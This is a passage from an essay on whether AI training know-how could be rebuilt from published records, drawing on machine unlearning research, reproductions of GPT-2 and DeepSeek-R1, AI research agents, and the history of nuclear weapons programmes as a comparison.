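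Model weight files are larger than most code files, but they can still fit on ordinary storage devices. Weights usually take two bytes per parameter, so SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needs about 6 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. BLOOM, with 176 billion, needs about 352 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Models may also help to record skills that experts have never written down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tested this on maths tutoring. OpenAI's GPT-4o read conversations in which a child had made a mistake, along with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply, and wrote out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. Groups of people who had never tutored maths then responded to similar mistakes, with different guidance or none. Those who read GPT-4o's steps came closer to the experts' scores than those who read an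 account that the experts had given in interviews.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to preserve a skill, though maths tutoring is a long way from training models. GPT-4o also did most of the scoring, and it may score replies higher if they follow its own advice, although the researchers compared its ratings with those of experienced tutors. The method also needs records of experts at work. In machine learning, Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, and the BLOOM team published something similar. The leading companies must have far more of these records, but they keep them private.

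### Removing knowledge from a model

If a model's weights store knowledge, someone might try to delete the knowledge of machine learning from them and leave the rest. Researchers call this machine unlearning, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.

Knowledge is hard to remove from a neural network because of how the network stores it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains that older, rule-based systems kept their facts in a database, where a programmer could find and remove an entry. A neural network generally has no separate weight for each fact or rule. What it has learned is spread across many weights, and each weight contributes to many things. Researchers can sometimes edit a single fact. In one experiment Budding describes, they changed a model's record of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin, and the model then wrote of passing the Brandenburg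 Gate on the way there. But the knowledge of how to train a neural network is much more than a single fact, and it overlaps with calculus, statistics and ordinary programming, so removing it thoroughly would probably damage those as well.

Unlearning methods that seem to work often leave the information in the model's weights and only keep it out of the model's answers. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and then tested them on the rest, which could not be guessed from the facts used in retraining. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the untrained facts, so most of the information had evidently remained in the weights.

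Unlearning might help a company release a safer model, but even a perfect method would work only on copies that the person doing the removal could edit. The owner of a downloaded model has no reason to install a version that knows less.

### Whether models hold tacit knowledge

Whether downloaded weights could replace an expert depends partly on whether models can have tacit knowledge, which philosophers and sociologists dispute. Budding argues that they can. She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition: a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not written anywhere in it but some structure inside it corresponds to the rule and causes its behaviour. Behaving as if it followed the rule is not enough. A network that sorts cats from dogs might rely on the ears or the pupils, and if every cat in the test has both pointy ears and slitted pupils, we can't tell from its answers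 which it uses. The Eiffel Tower experiment provides the kind of evidence this definition requires, because the researchers found a structure, changed it, and saw related answers change to match. Budding calls the evidence preliminary.

Collins and Thorne take the opposite view. Their main example is a survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard way of detecting the waves. The paper looked professional and its author was a physics professor, but the physicists decided not to follow it up, for reasons such as never having heard of the author or the journal, or recognising an outdated type of crank argument. Collins and Thorne say that scientists learn this kind of judgement mostly by talking in small expert groups, and that language models, which learn from text, don't have access to those conversations. They argue that when a model starts to get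 something right that it used to get wrong, it is usually because people have written about it in the meantime. They cite a trick version of a well-known puzzle that ChatGPT failed in 2023 but language models could solve about a year later.

The two sides mean different things by tacit knowledge. On Budding's definition, a model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is can be tacit, even though people can easily write that fact down. Even if she is completely right, it does not follow that a model has the judgement of an engineer who has rescued twenty failing training runs. Collins and Thorne mean knowledge that people have not yet written down, which is the kind that matters for rebuilding.

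However, their explanation of why models improve seems too strong. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) mentions a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Someone found it with an AI model and announced it in July 2026, and anyone can check it with a short calculation. The paper also mentions a system that proved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. No one had written those solutions down for a model to copy. Chuma and colleagues add that the strongest such systems decide where to search using judgements stored in their weights that nobody can put into words. That looks like skill without a written rule, at least in a field where a computer can check every answer.

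The point about conversation is harder to dismiss. Chuma and colleagues describe Collins's division of tacit knowledge into three kinds: relational, which people could write down but haven't; somatic, which depends on the body; and collective, which a person gets only by belonging to a community. The BLOOM team's lesson about number formats and dirty data was relational. Only a model trained after somebody wrote it down could contain it. Knowing which research ideas are worth a year's work may be collective, in which case neither an archive nor a set of weights would contain it.

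### What the laboratories keep to themselves

The public stores contain only what someone chose to publish, and frontier developers have been publishing less. Talisman traces the change through OpenAI's reports. In 2019 and 2020 the company described the design, size and data of GPT-2 and GPT-3 in some detail. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the architecture, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. The document it released with GPT-5 in August 2025 disclosed nothing about parameters, compute or training data. In 2025 Meta, which had long published freely, also restricted what its research staff could publish, and Yann LeCun, its best-known scientist, left that November. Talisman campaigns for open knowledge and describes the change as a decline, but Stanford HAI's counts show the same trend.

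Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and they made it open source for only 4. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. Stanford HAI also credits only 6 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 to industry alone, down from 19 in 2022, while companies continued to produce more than 90% of notable models. The citation figures are weaker evidence than the missing code, because they will change as newer papers are cited and they exclude papers that companies wrote with universities.

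Chinese companies have published more of their methods, or at least have not cut back. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model was, by Talisman's account, the first public description of how to train a frontier-scale model with eight-bit numbers, which take less memory and computing time than the usual sixteen-bit ones. The company later put a paper on its R1 model through peer review at *Nature*, which published 64 pages of correspondence with the reviewers. Other developers have adopted methods published in this way. A training technique that DeepSeek described in February 2024 is now in one of Hugging Face's standard libraries, and an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) from Moonshot's Kimi K2 paper of July 2025 appeared in other groups' research within months. A method that one laboratory keeps secret can therefore become public when another works it out and publishes it. This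 depends on a few companies continuing to see publishing as good for business, and Meta's example suggests that they can change their minds.

Even detailed technical reports leave out some of what a developer learned. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's official training run at $5.576 million, a figure it said excluded earlier research and experiments. The paper likewise covers failed methods in much less detail than the one that worked, and it doesn't establish whether outsiders could follow that method. Knowledge of the failures remains with DeepSeek's staff and in its internal records.

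Nobody outside the laboratories knows how many people or files hold these unpublished methods. Presumably, hundreds or thousands of people in each company know them, and they are stored on internal systems that a few administrators could wipe. The secrets may not be very secure, though. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, testified to a United States Senate committee in September 2024 that for long periods he or hundreds of colleagues could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

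## Tests of rebuilding from published material alone

Laboratories' secrets matter less if competent outsiders can work them out. The closest thing to a controlled test of whether they can comes from nuclear weapons. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, asked a few young physicists who had never worked on weapons to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. Officials expected more countries to get the bomb but could not say how many, so they spoke of the "Nth country", and the laboratory called its test the Nth Country Experiment.

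### A bomb designed from library books

David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had both just finished doctorates, started work half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Frank (1967) reports in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* that Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and that Selden could not remember having heard of implosion, the method they later chose.

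The physicists could read anything unclassified and ask for help with calculations. When they wanted an experiment done, they described it on paper, and a committee of senior laboratory staff stood in for the people who would have carried it out. All contact about the design took place in writing because the managers worried that an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might give something away, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The physicists also recorded every possible leak they noticed. Once, a secretary rushed to collect seminar notices that somebody had sent out before the laboratory had declassified them, and the physicists concluded that the topic must be important.

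They submitted a design for a plutonium implosion bomb in December 1966, after about three person-years of work spread over two and a half years. It was too big for a missile, but an aeroplane or a truck could have carried it. They thought they had two advantages over the wartime designers of the first bombs at Los Alamos: they could read twenty years of later publications, and they knew that a bomb was possible. *Nth Country Experiment* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2019) points out that some of those publications existed because the American and Soviet governments had promoted civil nuclear power abroad. Knowing that a bomb would work may have helped even more. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, telling Congress in 1945 that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off".

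Whether the new design would have gone off is disputed. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, reviewed it for the official report. The laboratory's calculations, which used computer programs the newcomers did not have, differed from two of the newcomers' figures. The reviewers thought the newcomers had no good reason to be confident about the size of the explosion. Government censors have removed the figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the differences were.

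In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues that people should stop citing the experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design. He found nothing in the report to suggest that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work. The best evidence that the designers were right was Dobson's memory, decades later, that Frank had told them it would have exploded with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein thinks this could mean almost anything. He guesses that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, well below that of the Hiroshima bomb.

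Papers that the National Security Archive published in 2025 are some evidence against his view. When Dobson and Selden toured government offices to present their work, Frank introduced them by saying the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice described "a workable nuclear weapons design". Officials presumably got this assessment from Livermore, which had run the calculations. The bomb would therefore probably have exploded, but perhaps with less force than its designers predicted.

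Wellerstein thinks it is harder to know that a bomb will work than to draw one. American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had corrected their equations against a long series of test explosions. Dobson and Selden had only a hypothetical test, and they learned its result only after they had finished. They believed that published material had let them produce a credible design, comparable to the weapons of 1945, without a real test. But they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb, like those of the 1950s, without testing.

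The experiment also left out most of the work of making a bomb. Under its rules, the physicists assumed that any material could be made in any shape. The Soviet and British programmes, which each set out to copy the first American plutonium bomb, could not assume that. An appendix to the report estimated that the plant to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff.

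The physicists were not typical newcomers either. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The committee may also have helped them unintentionally, since its members knew how the experiments should turn out, whereas a real Nth country would have had to run the experiments and interpret messy results. But the rule about writing slowed them down. Frank thought they had missed the chance to explain and defend their ideas to colleagues, and the designers complained about the time spent choosing their words and interpreting the replies.

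Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test in machine learning, with able newcomers kept away from everyone who has trained a large model. The evidence comes from people who tried to match a published model for their own reasons. Most of them were already experienced and could talk to others in the field, so their results are better evidence of what specialists can do with public material than of what a beginner could learn from it. They also had a big advantage over Dobson and Selden, because an engineer can train a small model in minutes, measure how good it is, and try again.

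### Retraining GPT-2

The cheapest rebuild is of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI trained the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, for a week on 32 Google chips, at a cost of about $43,000. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) describes training a model that beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 benchmarks. The run took about three hours on eight rented H100 chips and cost $73, nearly 600 times less than OpenAI's.

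OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 and eventually its weights, but it never released the web pages it trained the model on. Karpathy instead used FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages prepared by Hugging Face. His project, nanochat, also includes the steps that turn a trained model into a chatbot, and it totaled about 8,000 lines of code at launch (Willison, *nanochat*). Anyone can download it, rent the same chips and repeat the run.

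But Karpathy is hardly an outsider. He was a founding member of OpenAI, although he left before it built GPT-2. He also took most of his improvements from another public project, in which volunteers compete to train a small model as fast as possible. Someone new to the field can repeat his run because many specialists have already solved the hard problems.

Someone who had only the publications of 2019 would not get the cost of rebuilding GPT-2 down to $73. Karpathy attributes the saving to better chips, software, algorithms and data, all of which other people produced over the next seven years. If the field had stopped in 2019, rebuilding GPT-2 would presumably still cost tens of thousands of dollars. That is affordable, but by the same reasoning a frontier model would cost far more.

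### Reproducing DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 is a better test, because it was close to the frontier when it came out in January 2025 and other groups immediately began trying to reproduce it. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek released the weights and, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), more detail than usual about the training. But it did not release the data or the settings for the main stages. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek had probably filtered the data heavily and corrected some of it afterwards, work that a paper can mention in one line.

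*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to reproduce the model. Many groups used distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers. They collected maths and programming problems, had R1 solve them, discarded the solutions that failed an automatic check, and trained a smaller model to imitate the rest. DeepSeek had done the same with 800,000 examples, and its 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard exam for school students. The Light-R1 project used about 79,000 examples and scored 73.0% with a model of the same size. The LIMO project scored 57.1% with only 817 carefully chosen problems, using solutions from human experts and several models, including R1.

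Scores like these can be too high if the exam questions were in the training data. In this part of the survey, only the Light-R1 and LIMO reports mentioned checking for this properly, so their results deserve more trust than the others.

Distillation is quick and cheap, but it requires a finished model to copy from. Someone with DeepSeek's paper but no working copy of R1 or a similar model could not have produced most of these datasets. As evidence about premise 3, the distilled models therefore show how useful it is to keep weights, but they provide little information about what people could do with documents alone.

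Other groups attempted the harder part, which was to teach a model to reason without giving it any worked solutions. DeepSeek had published the algorithm, called GRPO. The model answers each question several times, and a program gives each answer a reward r<sub>i</sub>, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − m) / s,

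where m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes the words in answers with a positive A<sub>i</sub> more likely and the words in answers with a negative A<sub>i</sub> less likely.

DeepSeek reported a score of 47% on the AIME after training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with this algorithm. According to *DAPO* (2025), a team at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, started from the same Qwen model, applied the algorithm as published, and got 30%.

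The team then found changes that closed the gap. Ignoring answers cut off for running too long raised the score to 36%. The algorithm limits how far one round of training can change the probability of a word. Loosening the upper limit, so that the model would keep trying unusual words, brought the score to 38%. A gradual penalty for very long answers raised it to 41%, and giving every word equal weight, regardless of the answer's length, raised it to 42%.

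The last change helped most. If the model gets a question right every time or wrong every time, every reward equals the average, so every A<sub>i</sub> is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The team replaced such questions until each batch contained only those the model got right only some of the time. This brought the score to 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. *APPO* (2026), a later paper on training methods, describes the changes as remedies for unstable training and for models settling too early on one way of answering, both common problems in attempts to follow DeepSeek's method.

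ByteDance published these changes along with its code, and anyone who reads about them can understand them. Like the BLOOM team's lesson, they were discovered through trial and error but can be written down in a few sentences. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether its engineers made the same changes or reached the same result another way. The ByteDance team also had the advantage that Groves described, since it knew that 47% was possible and could treat 30% as a sign that something was missing.

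A second group had similar success within a few months of R1's release. *SRPO* (2025) reports 50.0% on the same exam and 41.6% on a programming test where DeepSeek's model had scored 40.2%. The exam has only 30 questions, so the gap between 47% and 50% is about one question. It is safer to say that both groups matched DeepSeek than that they beat it.

However, ByteDance trains large models of its own, so its staff already had plenty of unwritten skill. The team also started with a model that Alibaba had already trained on an enormous amount of text, and that training is the most expensive part of building a language model. The BLOOM project is still the main comparison for that part. Some developers now leave far less for others to work out. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and training code for its OLMo models as well as the weights, so people who repeat the work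 can compare each stage with the original.

### What the logs and manuals contain

Engineers sometimes publish records of their work that include what a finished paper leaves out. Meta's 2022 logbook for OPT-175B covers the crashes and restarts described earlier, and Hugging Face's later manuals give advice based on such episodes, including some of the company's own mistakes. A team that reads them can avoid those mistakes but will still need practice to cope with new ones.

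Karpathy's notes on nanochat contain simple advice that is hard to apply. He found that a setting tuned on small models did not suit a larger one, and he advises checking everything at the size you intend to build. But he also says that many ideas carry over from small models to large ones, and he does most of his own experiments on small models to save time. Deciding which small-model results to trust takes judgement. One reader asked him which methods had worked on small models and failed on bigger ones, because the post gave only a general list of what had and had not worked.

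Karpathy adds that it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to rule an idea out, because sometimes an idea works only after several attempts. A list of failures is therefore less reliable than a list of successes. A newcomer who reads that a method failed cannot tell whether the idea was bad or the person trying it made a mistake, though someone who was there might have some sense of which it was.

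### AI agents as rebuilders

Researchers can repeat this kind of test under controlled conditions with AI agents, language models that can run programs and work through a long task on their own. A researcher can give an agent only a paper, then read a complete record of what it did.

The best-known test of this kind is PaperBench (2025), which gives an agent 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference and requires it to write the code from scratch and reproduce the results. According to *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), the testers worked with each paper's authors to break the job down into a tree of small requirements, and a language model decides whether the agent has met each one. The score is a weighted average, so an agent that scores 30% has met about a third of the requirements by weight and may not have fully reproduced a single paper.

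*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports the newest average scores: 30.5% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 33.7% with GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model. The same models scored between 19% and 23% with the simpler instructions and tools that came with the benchmark. Organising the agent's work better therefore added about ten points, with no change to the model or the papers.

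These scores probably understate what agents can do now, because neither model was the strongest available in April 2026 and much better ones have come out since. It is also hard to say what a low score means for the argument about knowledge, because the paper may have left out something essential or the agent may have made mistakes that a competent person would have avoided. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which extends the idea to twelve research areas, at least requires evidence that the tester can reproduce by rerunning the agent's work, so the agent cannot earn credit for code that only looks right.

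Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a harder task. They took the main research questions from two papers submitted to a conference but not yet public, and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments and full access to the internet. The researchers who wrote the two papers then marked the results as they would a conference submission.

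The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the software that ran the agent, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Among the researchers' collaborators, nine of the eleven who made a prediction had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

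The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' initial ideas, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small tests that could not have shown whether they worked. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents qualified their claims instead of looking for a better approach. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

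The team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw mostly the same faults, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They have published the logs and reviews, except for material on the paper that is still private, so sceptics can check much of the work.

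Rebuilding a published model is more like engineering than research, because the rebuilders already know what the result should be and can measure how close they are. Agents do well when there is a fixed score to improve. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, proposes comparing agents with people in public contests to train a small model quickly, and Kirgis and colleagues cite a company's report that its agents had already beaten the human record in one such contest. Record times for nanochat have also kept falling. RepoPilot, an automatically generated guide to software projects, lists a best time of 1.65 hours by March 2026 and credits the last two entries to "autoresearch", in which an agent edits the training code and keeps the changes that help. A few competent people with a good stored model might therefore be able to rebuild published systems without recruiting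 many experienced engineers. Advancing the frontier would still require the judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment lacked.

### How long a secret lasts

The time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed models, whose makers don't release the weights, is an indirect measure of how well outsiders recover unpublished methods. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that this delay had averaged four months since January. They used an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

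Other comparisons give different delays for open models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, but by then the best closed model was well ahead of both. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of furniture assembly from photographs on which open models were about seven months behind. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* estimates that open models took more than a year to reach the level of the older GPT-4, whereas the open model R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's first public reasoning model.

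Benchmarks can also make an open model look closer to the best closed models than it is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite its benchmark scores. They think this changed in the summer of 2026, when GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 became good enough for many of the programming jobs people had been paying Anthropic to do.

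The four-month delay may not show how quickly secrets get out, because an open model can catch up without its makers learning how the closed one works. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about eleven times as many. Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the number of operations needed by a factor of three each year, which would explain a factor of only about 1.7 over that period. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and could be badly wrong. If it is roughly right, Moonshot must have had unusually good methods or some other kind of help.

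Developers can get help from distillation. The rebuilds of R1 showed how much a model can learn from a few thousand answers, and anyone can pay for answers from a closed model too. Engineers who change jobs also bring what they know, including which ideas their old employer tried and gave up on, and no contract can make them forget it. Rivals may also discover the same method independently, as ByteDance's team did when it worked out its own solutions to the gaps in DeepSeek's paper.

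The delay is an imperfect measure even of the time it takes to catch up. A company may use a method internally for months before it releases the model, so the secret is older than it looks. But a rival that already knows the method may still need months to obtain chips and finish a training run, which lengthens the delay but not the time the method stayed secret.

Some of these channels would not survive in the situations the argument is about. If both the people who now train frontier models and their models were gone, rebuilders could not hire those people or distil those models. They would have only the published record and their own experiments, and four months would almost certainly be too short an estimate. The year or more it took to match GPT-4 may be a better guide, although the companies that did it had experienced staff, thousands of chips and a working GPT-4 to compare their results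 with.

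## What bomb designers and bomb programmes reveal about unwritten skill

Several governments have been in a similar position, wanting to build nuclear weapons after another country had already done so, and most could not hire anyone who had designed one. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) examined how these programmes fared, traced the growth of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. They based their claim that the world could uninvent nuclear weapons on this evidence.

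### A laboratory planned for forty-three people

When Los Alamos opened in 1943, physicists already understood in principle how a bomb would work, and many of them expected the rest to be easy. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner had advised him not to join, because building a bomb would be simple once somebody had produced the plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, thought in 1942 that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

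Not all of this growth is evidence of tacit knowledge. Some of it came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of beside the reactors that made it. The staff also lacked a piece of explicit knowledge until 1944, when they discovered that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had tested earlier, and they had to abandon the design they had planned for it.

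But MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of the growth to practical engineering that the physicists had underestimated. They had expected to buy some components from the armed forces but ended up designing and testing them themselves. They hired an entomologist and other biologists, who were used to handling very small samples. The physicists' work in one branch of physics, which few of them knew well, stayed too formal and mathematical until Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist with long experience, gave them a more intuitive understanding.

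Los Alamos also depended on skills that its recruits had learned elsewhere. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal, Dennis observes that almost every technically minded man in America between the wars had amateur radio as a hobby. So young physicists arrived knowing how to solder, find faults in equipment and read circuit diagrams. Anyone trying to remove the ability to build bombs would probably overlook these skills, because nobody thinks of them as knowledge about bombs.

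### What the designers said about their work

By the 1980s bomb design had become fairly routine, and some staff found it dull. Designers used computer programs, which they called codes, of between 100,000 and a million lines. People had been writing such programs for forty years, so one might expect most of the skill to have become explicit.

The designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their computer codes were approximations and left out important parts of the physics. One designer estimated that the codes explained 95 per cent of what happened at best, and sometimes only half. The designers considered a prediction pretty good if the measured force of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why, so they could not tell whether it would be right the next time.

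Designers filled these gaps with what they called judgement, a feel for what would work and which results to trust. They acquired it over years of comparing calculations with tests. One designer tried to put it all into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic". A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The group was tiny by any available count. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy. The peak, around 1976, was eighty. Dennis gives a figure of fifty for the height of the Cold War, which is hard to reconcile with that peak.

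Designers also relied on each other's judgement. Senior designers reviewed the work of junior ones, and no design went into production without long scrutiny. One designer guessed that only one proposal in twenty reached a nuclear test. A newcomer with the codes but no senior colleagues would therefore have had to learn alone which of their own ideas were bad.

The people who made the weapons had unwritten skills too. At one stage of production, workers judged by eye whether a metal surface was clean, because no instrument they had tried worked as well. Parts picked up small nicks and scratches, and the factories asked the laboratories whether each one mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore answered 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon. Even a complete set of drawings would not have let another factory make an identical weapon years later, because suppliers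 close, materials change, and the new workers would not know how the old ones handled what the drawings left out.

MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that this testimony may be self-interested. The United States was considering a ban on nuclear tests, and designers who opposed it had a reason to say that their judgement could not survive without testing. But the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that unwritten skill mattered, and the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their own work, did not claim that the codes were enough. That makes it less likely that the designers invented the problem, but they may still have exaggerated it.

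A bigger difficulty in applying the interviews to rebuilding is that nearly all the designers had worked on advanced warheads, which were small and light and left little margin for error. Heavier, simpler weapons leave more room for error. The interviews are therefore good evidence that a country could lose the ability to make modern warheads, but weaker evidence that it could lose the ability to make a crude bomb.

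### Two copies that took longer than the original

MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology, in which some dates are approximate, gives little sign that a detailed description of a working bomb let a country build one in much less time than the Americans needed. If written knowledge were enough, such a description should have saved a lot of time.

| Country | Start | First test | Years taken | Significant contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
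|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

The Soviet team had documents describing the American bomb, but nobody on the team had built one before. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article, Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American bomb in June 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet designers, was already working on a different bomb, but he and his colleagues decided that copying the American one would be safer. Although Stalin gave the work the highest priority, it took four years.

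Much of that time went on creating an industry to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. But the design work also needed far more people than Khariton had expected. He asked for 70, and somebody asked him why he needed so many, but in the end he needed many times that number. He said later that Fuchs's information had not greatly reduced the experimental work, and that his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. Some of this work was presumably done to check the information, since building a bomb from a spy's papers without confirming them would have been reckless. Most of the trouble seems to have come from engineering. The scientists knew little about mass production, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer, General Dukhov, as Khariton's deputy.

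The British also had veterans, since more than twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos. These scientists had to leave the written records behind, and an American law of 1946 ended the collaboration. Those who joined the British project wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially helpful because his memory was outstanding and, unlike the others, he had taken papers with him.

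The veterans could list the parts of the bomb and explain how it worked. But none had worked in every division of Los Alamos, and they often knew what a finished part should be like without knowing how to make it. The first plans, in 1944, were for fewer than 400 staff across all of Britain's atomic research, including reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

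Several causes of the British delay had little to do with skill. Other parts of the government were slow to release experienced staff, and Britain had less money than the United States to spend on producing plutonium. The team also stopped making an exact copy because they thought it unsafe for an aeroplane to take off with a fully assembled bomb. Their leader, William Penney, changed the design in 1950, and the team changed it again the following year.

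Both countries had a detailed description and still had to do most of the work, even though Britain also had twenty people who had taken part in the American project. The difference of a year or two does not prove that copying is harder than inventing, because the Americans had far more money and were working in the middle of a war.

### Separating the design from the materials

These programmes had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium while they designed a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that we therefore cannot tell from the dates how long design alone would have taken. Two other cases provide a little evidence on this.

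The Livermore laboratory, which opened in 1952, could draw on American stocks of nuclear material and read the documents from Los Alamos. Even so, its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first explosion was too weak to destroy the tower holding the bomb. The laboratory had no successful test until March 1955. Dennis blames the failures partly on a lack of tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so the failures may show only that new designs are risky. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the view that outsiders cannot learn the skill.

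Pakistan is a better test, if the reports are true. According to the news reports that Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan plans for a bomb and, in 1982, enough enriched uranium to make two. American officials said the Pakistanis still took several years to master the design, even though China had already tested it. A lack of material cannot explain that delay. However, the report about the uranium relies on accounts by A. Q. Khan, who worked on Pakistan's own enrichment programme, and outsiders know little about what Pakistan did with the uranium.

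France and China built their bombs without copying an earlier design or having much contact with earlier designers. France had more than 750 people working on its weapon in 1957, not counting those producing plutonium, and three times as many two years later. China's effort involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to look for uranium. The Soviet Union supplied a reactor and trained thousands of Chinese engineers, but its weapons designers revealed so little that the Chinese remembered them as "mute monks". After the designers left in 1960, the Chinese recovered useful information from documents the Soviets had shredded.

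Removing the experts might not end the capacity to build a bomb. If every American bomb designer had vanished in 1955, France and China would probably have built their bombs on much the same schedule, since they were not learning from those designers. Stopping them by removing people would have meant removing physicists and engineers who had never worked on a bomb. Even that might not have been enough, because China trained so many of its people during the programme.

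### Iraq and the limits of shopping

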